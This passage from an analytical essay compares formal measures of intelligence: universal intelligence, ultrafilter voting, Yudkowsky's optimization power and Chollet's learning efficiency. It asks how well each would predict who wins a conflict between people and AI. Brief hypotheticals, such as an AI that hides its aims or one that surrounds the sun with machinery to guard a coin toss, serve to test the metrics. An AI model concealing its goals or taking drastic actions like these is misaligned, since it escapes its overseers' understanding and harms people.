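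This rule might not exclude much either. Leike and Hutter estimate that ten extra bits are enough to run ordinary programs on a machine that makes AIXI follow a habit whenever it expects at least 0.001 from it. The translator in the other direction needs to describe little more than the ordinary machine and the habit, which can be as simple as "do nothing".

The problem is worse for agents than for programs that only predict. A predictor sees what happens next whatever it guessed, so bad initial beliefs cause only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent sees only the results of its own actions, so its beliefs can prevent it from getting the evidence that would correct them. One remedy is to make the agent explore. Leike and Hutter mention a modified agent that, on average, performs about as well as possible in the long run, whichever machine it starts from. But it has to try actions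 that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and an agent in a serious conflict might not survive them.

Fox objected that nobody can compute universal intelligence. To find an environment's complexity, we would have to run all the shorter programs and see what they produce, but some of them never stop, and there is no general way to tell which. Legg and Hutter compare this to randomness. No finite set of tests can prove that a sequence is random, but we still have a clear definition of randomness, and better tests bring us closer to it. This is a fair reply about incomputability, but it doesn't help with the choice of reference machine, because until we choose one there is no definite score to approximate.

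### Environments unlike ours

Conflicts between people and AI systems will take place on Earth, which is only one of infinitely many environments in the sum. Hibbard points out that agents that already know a lot about Earth will do better here than AIXI, which has to start from nothing. For example, an ordinary self-driving system would drive a car better than AIXI would, even though it would do worse in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

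Hutter proved that no agent can beat AIXI in one environment without doing worse than AIXI in another. Leike and Hutter later showed that the same is true of every agent, so the result does not set AIXI apart. However badly an agent behaves, we can describe an environment that rewards exactly that behaviour and punishes everything else.

Legg and Hutter doubted that people would score very high on their measure. Much of the human brain specializes in processing information from human senses, which doesn't help in most computable environments. People might therefore score lower than some learning programs that they could easily defeat in any real conflict.

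Alexander (2019) objects in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that the weights give complex environments too little influence. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in the rest. An agent could therefore do very badly in almost every environment and still get a good score.

To make the measure more relevant to the real world, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed *pragmatic general intelligence* in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). We choose how likely each environment is and, separately, how likely each goal is. The score is the agent's expected performance with those goals in those environments. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) restates the definition and adds that we should measure performance over whatever time the goal naturally takes.

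Goertzel's version requires us to choose the weights, which Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid. If we give most of the weight to online auctions, the bidding program may count as more intelligent than any collector. If we include all the ways people compete for property, such as lawsuits and changes in the law, it will probably count as much less intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel have philosophical objections to any such weighting. For our question, I still prefer Goertzel's version because the choice is explicit rather than hidden.

 

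The formula also leaves out how much computing an agent needs. Legg and Hutter thought that including a limit on resources in the definition would be either unnecessary or wrong. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent because its brain is smaller. Goertzel's second measure, *efficient pragmatic general intelligence*, does adjust an agent's performance on each goal for the computing it used.

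Neither approach quite fits a conflict, where the outcome depends on how well each side can do before the deadline with the computers it has. If one program achieves 0.9 with 100 units of computing and another achieves 0.3 with one unit, dividing performance by effort puts the second far ahead, at 0.3 per unit against 0.009. But the first will usually win if both finish in time. If an auction closes before the first program has worked out its bid, that program gets nothing, and AIXI would lose every auction because it would never finish its calculation.

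Universal intelligence can also underrate an AI that has its own goals. It measures how well an agent pursues the rewards that an environment provides. An AI that doesn't care about those rewards may ignore them and get a low score, however good it is at achieving its own goals. The score is therefore most reliable for agents that we know are trying to earn the rewards.

The measure also gives little weight to environments that contain a capable opponent, because they are usually complex. If the shortest description of an environment with a human opponent were only a million bits long, its weight would be 2^(−1,000,000), which is less than 1 divided by a number with 300,000 digits. An agent's score would be almost the same whether it won or lost every contest with this person. A high score might still go along with skill against people, since both require learning and planning, but researchers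 would have to establish that by studying agents, because it doesn't follow from the formula.

The theory has particular trouble with opponents as complex as the agent. AIXI considers only computable environments but isn't itself computable, so if two AIXIs met, each would face an opponent that was not among the possibilities it considers. Ordinary programs have a similar problem. In Hibbard's prediction game, the winning predictor needed vastly more computing power than the evader it simulated, and two opponents can't both have that advantage. Even a perfect average over environments wouldn't determine who wins a particular pairing, since direct contests can form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

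### An approximate test

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the theory into a test a computer can run. They avoided calculating Kolmogorov complexity by generating the programs that describe environments at random, one bit at a time. Each extra bit halves the chance of getting a particular program, so short programs come up more often. The average reward over a random sample therefore gives simple environments more weight automatically.

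For their reference machine, Legg and Veness chose BF, a programming language with only eight commands, and added a ninth for random events. They threw out any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. The first bit of each program determined whether all its rewards were reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

They tested most of their agents on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 rounds in each environment, the agents ranked in the expected order. The random agent scored lowest, then one that just tracked which action gave the most reward, then several standard learning programs, and a computable approximation of AIXI scored highest. With fewer rounds, the AIXI approximation lost its lead because it learned slowly, but the others stayed in the same order.

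The order also stayed the same when Legg and Veness made small changes to the machine, such as using a larger set of symbols. This is encouraging, but it falls far short of answering Leike and Hutter, whose paper appeared four years later, because all the variants were versions of one language, BF. Legg and Veness acknowledged that they had only one data point, but they took some comfort in BF being the first and only machine they had tried.

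Legg and Veness also discussed how the choice of machine could make the test more realistic. A language built around lists would give more weight to environments that involve lists. A more complex machine could include three-dimensional space and basic physics, so that the likely environments resembled the real world, but it would be much harder to build. The environments in the BF test were unfamiliar. When Legg and Veness looked at programs about 30 symbols long, many seemed incomprehensible to them.

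Legg and Veness didn't test people, but they describe an experiment by another group that did. Its environments had three, six or nine states, with random connections between them, and the rewards moved around according to a pattern. People did no better than Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns of this kind suit algorithms better than they suit people. If so, the result is good evidence that a test can be free of human bias and still be of very little use for predicting who would win a dispute on Earth.

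An older test, the C-test, had given sensible results with people. It resembles the letter puzzles in IQ tests, but a formal measure of complexity determines how hard each question is. The sequence "a, d, g, j" (the next letter is m) has a complexity of 9, and "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d" (the next letter is d) has 14. The measure counts a program's running time as well as its length, which makes it computable. Every question has one answer that is much simpler than the alternatives, so the choice of reference machine matters less. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that the test-taker only has to spot patterns, not act.

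### Letting the environments vote

Alexander, an analyst at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, proposed comparing two agents without giving either a score. Each environment "votes" for whichever agent earned more reward in it, or for a tie if they earned the same. The size of the lead doesn't matter, so an agent ahead by 10,000 points gets the same single vote as one ahead by 0.00001.

Counting the votes by majority, the obvious method, can produce a cycle. Suppose three agents earn these rewards in three environments.

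| Agent | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

A beats B in environments 1 and 3, so A wins that vote by two to one. B beats C in environments 1 and 2, and C beats A in environments 2 and 3. Each agent counts as more intelligent than one of the others and less intelligent than the third, so the votes don't produce a ranking. Legg and Hutter's formula can't have this problem, because it gives each agent a number, and numbers can always be ordered.

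Alexander avoids cycles with a device from mathematical logic called an *ultrafilter*. Before the vote, we decide which groups of environments are decisive, meaning that an agent wins if it does better in every environment in the group. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the four rules that these groups have to follow:

- The empty group is not decisive.
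- If a group is decisive, it remains so when we add more environments.
- If we divide all the environments into two groups, one of the two is decisive.
- If two groups are decisive, then so is their overlap, the group of environments that belong to both.

The last rule would be strange in an election, since two majorities may share only one voter, but it prevents cycles. Suppose A beats B in every environment in one decisive group, and B beats C in every environment in another. Then A beats C in every environment that belongs to both groups. Because this overlap is also decisive, A beats C overall.

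In the example, A ranks above B overall only if environments 1 and 3 are decisive together, and B ranks above C only if environments 1 and 2 are. Environment 1 is the only one in both groups, so it must be decisive on its own. The overall ranking is A, B, C, the same as in environment 1. C ranks above A in environments 2 and 3, but this has no effect on the overall ranking.

The same thing happens with any finite number of environments. Suppose none of them is decisive on its own. Then, by the third rule, the group of all environments except any given one is decisive. By the fourth rule, the overlap of all these groups is decisive too. But each environment is missing from one of the groups, so the overlap is empty, and the first rule does not allow an empty group to be decisive. So one environment must be decisive by itself, and it settles every comparison. This result is related to Arrow's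 theorem in economics, which shows that with finitely many voters, any voting system that meets certain reasonable conditions has a dictator.

Performance in a single environment is a bad measure of intelligence. Alexander shows that for any agent and any environment without randomness, another agent can get the same reward by blindly repeating the first agent's moves. If intelligence were measured only by reward in that environment, the two agents would count as equally intelligent.

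The argument no longer works with infinitely many environments. The fourth rule covers the overlap of two groups and, when applied repeatedly, of any finite number, but reaching the empty group would require combining infinitely many. Mathematicians have proved that there are ultrafilters in which no single environment is decisive, and that nobody can write down an explicit example of one. Alexander finds this fitting because it partly supports both those who think that intelligence can be defined and those who think that it can't.

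Requiring that no single environment be decisive makes the measure unsuitable for our purposes, because then no finite group of environments can be decisive either, by the same argument as before. A could beat B in every test anyone will ever run, and B might still rank as more intelligent. The real world would be one environment among infinitely many, and performance in it alone would not affect the ranking.

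Different ultrafilters can also rank the same agents differently. If A wins in all the even-numbered environments and B wins in all the odd-numbered ones, one of these groups has to be decisive, but the rules don't determine which. The choice of ultrafilter therefore creates much the same problem as the choice of reference machine. Alexander accepts this and suggests that different choices may correspond to different kinds of intelligence.

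Alexander's rules also treat teams oddly. Suppose one agent is excellent at chess and another at Go, and a team lets the first play all the chess games and the second do everything else. The team is then exactly as intelligent as one of its members, because either the chess environments or the remaining ones are decisive, and in the decisive group the team acts just like one of the two. Most people would say the team is more capable than either member, and a company or a government gets much of its strength from combining specialists this way.

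Alexander didn't intend the method for practical use or for people, and says that applying it to humans could be dangerous. Its advantage is that it is simple enough to prove theorems about. Alexander and Pedersen used it to study whether a ranking of agents stays the same when the formal rules change, for example from a setting where agents and environments can behave randomly to one where they can't. They found a condition that guarantees the ranking stays the same, and proved that some conversions between random and non-random settings can't meet it. The ranking might still stay the same under those conversions, because the condition may not be necessary. They couldn't prove similar results about Legg and Hutter's measure, whose infinite sums and incomputable weights make it much harder to work with.

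## Yudkowsky's optimization power

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed measuring an agent's *optimization power* by how improbable a single result would have been without the agent. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence instead averages an agent's success over infinitely many environments, most of which are nothing like a real dispute.

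### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts with an agent's preference ordering and a set of possible outcomes. Suppose an archive will give a collector one of 1,024 old maps, chosen at random unless someone intervenes. The collector ranks all the maps, talks to the archivist, and gets the fourth best.

We count the outcomes that the collector ranks at least as high as this one. There are four out of 1,024 possible outcomes, the map itself and the three above it, which gives a fraction of 1/256. We then take the negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction. Since 256 is 2^8, the collector exerted 8 bits of optimization power. Each further bit halves the size of the target, and 20 bits is about one in a million, as Yudkowsky notes in *Optimization*, another 2008 post. If the outcomes aren't equally likely, we add up the probabilities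 of those four instead of counting them.

Suppose a jealous rival wants the collector to get the worst map possible, and so ranks the maps in the opposite order. The collector's fourth-best map is 1,021st on the rival's list. The share of outcomes at least as good for the rival is 1,021/1,024, or about 0.004 bits. Comparing the two numbers shows who won, much as Fox's test does.

They don't record how well either side played. If two brilliant schemers cancel each other out and the collector gets the 512th-best map, each scores about 1 bit. They would have scored the same if they had both stayed at home and the lot had happened to fall in the middle. (Zero isn't the score for doing nothing, either. A random draw from the 1,024 maps earns the collector about 1.4 bits on average.)

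Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, discussed this problem in a June 2012 critique of the measure. He considered scoring an AI's optimization power while people try to stop it, but noted that a very powerful system with almost unachievable goals would still score close to zero. He wondered whether the difference between its scores with and without opposition would be more informative. The difference shows how much resistance lowers the system's score. But it is small both for a system that resistance can't stop and for a rock, which achieves nothing in either case, so we would need both scores.

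### From power to intelligence

Yudkowsky did not equate optimization power with intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

"Cross-domain" means that the agent can succeed at many kinds of task. A tiger fights far better than an unarmed person, but the person can throw it poisoned meat, and the tiger has no way to understand what is happening. One reader objected that people have similar weaknesses, and gave opaque mortgage-backed securities as an example. Yudkowsky replied that the victim of a bad security could at least have worked out the trick. For the same reason, he wanted a definition that gives credit for creative shortcuts, such as taking the opponent's queen off the chessboard by hand.

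To measure efficiency, Yudkowsky divides optimization power by the resources used. A senior AI researcher had once suggested measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky thought these should count against the system, because they are resources it uses to get its results. He calls evolution stupid by human standards because it needed millions of species and billions of years to make a butterfly, even though nobody could build one in 2008. Human engineers use far fewer resources and are catching up.

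Muehlhauser and Salamon adopted this definition in the final version of their paper, the draft of which had prompted the LessWrong discussion of two goals in one world. They reasoned that if two agents are equally good at getting what they want, but one needs much more computing and time, the other seems to be acting more intelligently.

### Hanson's objection

In the first comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that it wasn't yet clear what distinguished this quantity from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. If the collector had paid the archivist $50,000 for the fourth-best map, the score would still be 8 bits. Armstrong later made the same point with an idiot king, who has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant. Another reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account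 and becomes more powerful than Einstein overnight.

One participant answered that wealth is outsourced intelligence, because anyone who buys a phone pays engineers to be clever for them. That may be true of the phone, but it is evidence of the engineers' intelligence rather than the buyer's.

Yudkowsky's answer, explained in a post the next day, was to divide by resources. By this measure, the collector who persuaded the archivist for nothing is more intelligent than the one who paid $50,000. Hanson replied that this division made little sense, and a simple calculation supports him. A very crude method is to generate plans at random and keep the best. It reaches about 11 bits on average with 1,000 tries and about 21 with a million. The score per try falls by a factor of about 500, though the method is no less intelligent. Dividing by resources lowers an agent's score when it has more of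 them, because each extra bit usually takes more resources than the last.

Hanson proposed using a *production function*, which describes how output depends on each of several inputs. An economist studying a farm estimates how much the harvest would grow with one more worker or one more acre while everything else stays the same, rather than dividing the harvest by "resources". Similarly, we could treat intelligence as one of an agent's inputs and ask how the agent's results change when only intelligence changes. Psychologists and economists already do something like this with IQ. Hanson admitted that he didn't know how to extend the method to arbitrary systems, where someone has to decide which tasks belong together and which inputs count as intelligence.

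In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky set out what he wanted from a definition of intelligence and asked economists how they would meet those requirements. His main worry was about relying on market prices. Economists can add up very different goods because each has a price, but traders had to work out what the goods were worth. Someone has to value a new drug or a scientific hypothesis before it has a price, and we want an intelligent system to be able to do that. We also can't use market prices to measure how intelligent the market is. If a mind would give up two processors for one unit of memory, either memory really is worth twice as much or the mind is bad at using processors, and we can't tell which from outside. Yudkowsky also asked how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund, to question whether data on the economic value of human IQ would apply to very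 different minds.

Yudkowsky conceded that "divide by resources" was handwaving, a way of telling people to consider the resources a mind uses. If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratio is the same, but the second may well be the better design. He thought we might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one agent ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs can't be ranked.

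This seems right, and it is close to where Hanson began, since both of them end up comparing agents at equal resources.

### What the 8 bits depend on

Even without the division, the collector's 8 bits depend on several debatable choices. The largest is the baseline, the probabilities we assign to outcomes in the agent's absence. Suppose the archivist liked the collector and would have drawn the lot from the 16 best maps anyway. Then 4 of the 16 likely outcomes are at least as good as the actual one, and the collector's score falls from 8 bits to 2. If the archivist had planned to choose among the best four, the collector's score falls to zero, and the rival, who got the least bad of four bad outcomes, scores 2 bits. So we can use the measure to determine who won only after we agree on what would have happened otherwise.

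The score also rises if we add outcomes that nobody would want. Adding 1,024 blank sheets of paper to the draw raises the collector's result to 9 bits. Armstrong credits this problem to another LessWrong user, and illustrates it with an agent whose goal is to print the smallest number it can. Printing 0 is worth about 33 bits if the printer allows numbers of up to ten digits, and about 66 bits if it allows up to twenty.

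Finding the right baseline is hard because we have to imagine the world without the agent while keeping everything else the same. In Yudkowsky's example, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict the turns but is confident about where they will end up. We could score the friend's driving against a car that turns at random at every junction, but without the friend, Yudkowsky would probably have taken a taxi.

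The measure also uses only the order of the outcomes. Suppose the collector could get a map for $200, get it for $210, or go without, and gets it for $210. Two of the three outcomes are at least that good, so the score is 0.58 bits. It would be the same if the middle price were $490. Armstrong showed that this is a serious problem when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes, worth 0 to 7. The best scores 3 bits, the second best 2, and the fourth best 1. A coin toss between the best and the fourth best averages 2 bits, the same as getting the second best for certain. If the best outcome were worth ten trillion instead, the coin toss would be far better than the second-best outcome, but both would still score 2 bits.

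We also have to know what the agent wants. If 30 coin tosses give a jumbled string of heads and tails, a mind that wanted exactly that string would have exerted 30 bits of optimization power. To guard against goals invented after the fact, Yudkowsky requires that talk of goals shorten our description of what happens. Spelling out the string as somebody's goal takes 30 bits and saves 30 bits, so the description gets no shorter. If all the coins land heads, the goal is short to state, but so is "these coins always land heads", which doesn't mention a goal. Goals are most useful for describing something like Deep Blue, whose victory is much easier to predict than its moves.

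Hanson pointed out in the comments on *Optimization* that with enough freedom to invent preferences, we could explain any behaviour as optimization, though he added that this is rarely a problem in practice. Yudkowsky replied that most things we describe as optimizers keep the same preferences for longer than we watch them. That answer works for animals and people we know, but less well for an opponent that hides its aims. Such an opponent would look weak for the same reason that it could get a low universal intelligence score.

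Lucky results also count in full. A collector who said nothing to the archivist would still have one chance in 256 of getting 8 bits or more. Repeating the test would help rule out luck, since the probability of doing this ten times in a row by chance is about one in 10^24, but wars and elections don't repeat under the same conditions. An improbable result also isn't always evidence of an optimizer. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* observed that if we know any optimizer present would have achieved at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits suggests that there wasn't one.

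### Attempts to repair the measure

In May 2023, Matt MacDermott's *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried to account for how much better one outcome is than another. This requires a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number. These numbers have no natural zero or unit. Adding 50 to all of them, or doubling them, doesn't change the preferences they describe, so it shouldn't change a good measure of optimisation either.

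MacDermott's first idea was to measure each outcome's utility from the worst possible outcome upwards, then ask what share of the baseline's average utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If four equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the best supplies half of the total and scores 1 bit. If we add an outcome worth −1,000 that has no chance of happening, the best outcome's score rises to almost 2 bits, even though an impossible outcome shouldn't affect it. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* states that such additions can push the score as low as we like, but that doesn't follow from its formula, which moves the score back towards the one that Yudkowsky's ranking gives.

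Another approach uses John Wentworth's result that maximizing utility is equivalent to making the world easier to describe in a suitably chosen code. This measures optimization power in bits, but the bits only restate the utilities, so doubling the utilities doubles the bits.

In a follow-up that August, MacDermott and a co-author asked whether any measure could do everything they wanted. They scored actions, and compared each action's *expected utility*, its average utility weighted by probability, with that of a default. They had six formal requirements:

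- Tiny changes in the probabilities or utilities should change the score only slightly.
- Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number should make no difference.
- Adding the same number to all the utilities should make no difference.
- An action that leaves expected utility at its default level should score zero.
- An action with higher expected utility should score higher.
- An agent that chooses between two actions at random should get the average of their scores, weighted by the odds.

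Yudkowsky's measure fails several of these. Suppose three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4. One action always gets 3, and another has an equal chance of getting 0 or 4. The first action is worth more on average (3 rather than 2), but it scores only 0.58 bits, while the second averages 0.79.

They proved that a measure meets all six requirements only if it is expected utility, measured from the default in some chosen unit. For example, we could divide the collector's gain over the default by the difference in utility between getting the map for $200 and getting no map. Such a score is consistent, but it adds no information about the collector. We also can't use it to compare the collector with the dealer, because each agent's unit is defined only by that agent's own utilities. The reason for wanting a measure in bits was to compare agents with different goals.

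The result conflicts with a seventh requirement, that the measure be interesting and not weird. Because that requirement is informal, the result isn't quite an impossibility theorem. The proof allows units that depend on the default in complicated ways, and one of them might be useful, though the two called their result moderately strong evidence against that.

One solution is to drop the averaging requirement. The researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested measuring the smallest change to the default probabilities that would do at least as well as the agent did. An agent that changes the world drastically for a small gain then gets credit only for the small gain. This version meets the other five requirements but still needs default probabilities.

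*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, James Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a related measure of how goal-directed a system is. It gives algorithms for computing the measure, whether the system's utility function is known or only known to belong to some family of candidates. This helps with inferring what an agent wants, but a highly goal-directed system can still lose to a competitor.

### Prediction and steering

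Yudkowsky's more recent account does not use bits of optimization power. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn some other form of energy into motion. Likewise, they call anything intelligent if it does the work of intelligence, which they divide into predicting the world and steering it towards chosen outcomes. The stock market predicts the prices of companies better than nearly any individual, and the chess program Stockfish steers chessboards towards checkmate.

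We can score predictions without knowing what the predictor wants. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of a blue sky. If we pay her in proportion to the probability she gave to whatever happened, she expects 0.68 for an honest answer and 0.80 for claiming to be certain, so she will exaggerate. If we instead score her by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, her honest answer has the best expected score. She expects −0.72 for saying 80%, −0.79 for saying 90%, and an infinite penalty for claiming to be certain. Some other rules also reward honesty, but only the logarithm gives the same total whether we ask about the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground together or one after the other.

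Better predictors with the same information therefore tend to agree, but agents that are better at steering may still aim for different outcomes, because skill doesn't determine goals, a point also made in Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If Alice hates pineapple and Bob loves it, a pineapple pizza is a failure for Alice and a success for Bob, so we can't judge how well either steered without knowing their tastes.

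This division solves a problem from 2008, when some readers worried that a brilliant AI with no way to affect the world would have no optimization power. Yudkowsky had asked how we could tell Deep Blue's intelligence from that of an inert metal box if Deep Blue had no outputs. If an AI can answer questions but do nothing else, we can now score its predictions. We can also say that two opponents understand a situation equally well and differ only in what they want from it.

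But we no longer have a number for steering, and steering decides conflicts. Measuring it would again require the baseline and the ranking. Prediction scores use a fixed rule, but they still depend on which questions someone chooses, and the best forecaster of share prices may know nothing about the weather. We also can't fully separate prediction from steering. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that good prediction often requires experiments, and a scientist who discovers halfway through that she needs stronger magnets has to change her plans, which is steering.

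### Why an inefficient agent can win

If intelligence means efficiency, the more intelligent side can lose. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky treated optimization power, without dividing it by the resources used, as what matters for whether an AI could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale, however mechanical the AI may be. An AI with very little ability to steer the future can't do much good or harm, however efficiently it uses its resources.

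Suppose a skilled strategist considers ten plans and finds one as good as the best of a million random plans, which is about 20 bits of optimization. A computer checks ten million random plans and typically finds one worth about 24 bits. The computer's plan is better, although the computer gained only about a millionth as many bits per plan checked.

Brute force has limits, though. Each additional bit doubles the number of random plans the computer has to try, so matching a strategist who finds plans worth 60 bits would take about 10^18 tries. The computer also has to check plans by calculation, because its opponents will notice if it tries them out in the world.

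In *How to measure optimisation power*, a LessWrong discussion from May 2012, one participant said Yudkowsky's measure was of little practical use. An earlier complaint was that it ignores computing time, so the "best" method is usually to search through everything. The reply was that the time a method takes already affects the outcome. If people will smash an AI in a year unless it produces something, it gets nothing from a search that takes a century. As with AIXI in the auction, the deadline already penalizes slow methods, so there is no need to divide the score by computing time.

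Measuring optimization power in bits can also make a dangerous agent look weak. Another reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that the next toss of a certain coin not come up heads. It vaporizes the coin, then surrounds the sun with machinery to keep checking that the coin is gone. It scores about 1 bit, because half of all tosses would have met its goal anyway. We see the danger only if we score the outcome by people's preferences, because people would rank it near the bottom.

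Efficiency still matters for predicting what happens when resources change. A wasteful program in a data centre may beat an efficient one on a laptop today, then lose next month once someone moves the efficient one to the same data centre. We couldn't predict the second result from the first alone. We would need to know how each program's results improve with more resources, which is the curve Hanson asked for. The AI researcher François Chollet's measure of learning efficiency is related, but it treats experience as the resource.

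## Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) proposes measuring how efficiently a system learns, meaning how much new skill it gets from the knowledge it starts with and the experience it then has. A program that has practised on ten million auctions will probably bid more skilfully than a collector who has been to twenty. Chollet argues that such a result doesn't tell us which of the two is more intelligent, because the program may owe its skill entirely to practice.

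### Buying skill

Developers can give a program skill at a task in two ways. They can build in their own knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's engineers did with chess, or they can supply as much training data as the program needs. Chollet gives the example of a program that stores situations in a table, with a good response to each. When a situation isn't in the table, the program uses the response for the most similar one that is. With enough examples, which developers can generate without limit for any video game, even this program can play very well. But it never gets better at handling situations unlike its examples.

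Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that would also help with other tasks. A strong chess program may be evidence only of its engineers' intelligence.

OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. It could play only a restricted version, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found within days strategies that reliably beat it.

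### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The *scope* is the set of tasks we care about. *Priors* are what a system knows about a task before it starts learning, and *experience* is what it receives while learning. Each task contributes

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's score is the average over the scope. Value is how much we care about the task, and skill is the level the system reaches. If a system reaches that level only half the time, it gets half the credit.

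Chollet measures the other three terms with Kolmogorov complexity. He starts from the shortest program that does the task well enough, which we can call the solution.

- **Priors** are the share of the solution's information that the system contains at the start. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts, so a system that has memorized an encyclopedia loses almost nothing when it learns chess.
- **Experience** is the relevant, new information available to the system at each step, added up and divided by the length of the solution. If one learner gets everything it needs from ten lessons, the next ninety add nothing to its total. If another needs all hundred, they all count.
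- **Generalization difficulty** is the share of the solution that is still missing when we have both the initial system and the shortest program that would have been perfect in training.

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with numbers that a program has to label true or false. In training, the program learns that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The shortest rule that fits both examples is "positive numbers are true". If the test includes −0.1 and the correct label is "true", that rule gets it wrong, but a longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Generalization difficulty is zero when the shortest rule that worked in training is also good enough in the test.

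In an invented example, three programs learn the same card game and end up equally good at it. The solution is 1,000 bits long. Two of the programs, a quick learner and a slow learner, start with 200 of those bits, and every lesson contains the other 800. The quick learner absorbs all 800 in one lesson, so its experience is 800 divided by 1,000, or 0.8. The slow learner absorbs only 200 bits per lesson, so its four lessons contain 800, 600, 400 and 200 bits that it doesn't yet have. That adds up to 2,000 bits, or an experience of 2.0. Engineers gave the third program 900 bits in advance, and it learns the remaining 100 in one lesson.

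Suppose the best training-time program would leave 400 bits of the solution missing for each of the first two learners, but only 50 for the third, which started with most of the solution. We set value and skill to 1.

| Program | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Pre-programmed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

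The pre-programmed player has the same total of priors and experience as the quick learner, but it scores much lower because it had very little left to work out for itself.

Like universal intelligence, these scores are incomputable for real systems. The choice of reference machine distorts the scores less, though, because extra bits only change program lengths, rather than halving weights as they do in universal intelligence.

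In practice, Chollet recommends choosing tasks that both systems can learn and a level of skill that both can reach. We then make sure that they start with similar knowledge, and count how much experience each needs to reach that level. The formula leaves out computing, time, energy and risk, though Chollet says that other versions could include them. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that learning efficiency is all we mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. Chollet doesn't claim to have found the one true definition either.

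### Why the comparison needs a shared scope

Chollet thinks it is a mistake to try to measure every possible mind on one scale, as Legg and Hutter had hoped to do, because any learner is suited to some kinds of problem and not others. According to the No Free Lunch theorem, all methods of solving problems do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. But the problems that arise in our universe are a special selection, as Chollet acknowledges, so the theorem doesn't rule out a method that is good at all of them.

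Chollet's better evidence is that human abilities are uneven. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when researchers ask for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. People are also good at fitting flat shapes together, much worse in three dimensions, and hopeless in four. Chollet compares this to physical fitness, since a fit person can run, swim and climb mountains but would not survive on the surface of Venus.

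So we have to choose a scope, and Chollet chooses the tasks that matter to people, because those are the only ones we currently know how to assess. The choice is open, as in Goertzel's version of universal intelligence. (Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to any single score, however its author chooses the tasks.)

This makes sense for building humanlike AI, but it causes a problem for judging who would win a conflict. Chollet says human minds are not suited to some tasks, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers and planning more than a few years ahead. A fair comparison would leave these out because it only includes tasks that both sides can learn. But an AI that could plan decades ahead might win a conflict because of that ability.

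Chollet also wants the people and AI systems being compared to start with similar knowledge. He relies on a theory from developmental psychology called Core Knowledge, which holds that people are born with basic assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and geometry. We share most of these assumptions with other animals. A test that requires only this knowledge can't include words, or even arrows, since people have to learn what an arrow means. Psychologists haven't settled exactly what is innate, so this part of the design may need to change.

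### From puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet's test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each of its 1,000 puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, a diagonal line grows until it hits a red obstacle and then bounces off. The test-taker gets a new first grid and has three tries to draw the second from scratch with every cell correct. Every puzzle has a different rule, and Chollet kept 200 puzzles private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

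At least one of three people with high IQs solved each puzzle. Chollet thought that most people could solve most of the puzzles without practice, but hadn't yet tested a large group. In 2019 he knew of no machine-learning method that could make real progress on them.

ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, later concluded that many of the original puzzles revealed little about general intelligence, and in 2025 it introduced a second set, ARC-AGI-2. Untrained people can solve all of these puzzles too, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), but the winner of the 2025 contest solved only 24%.

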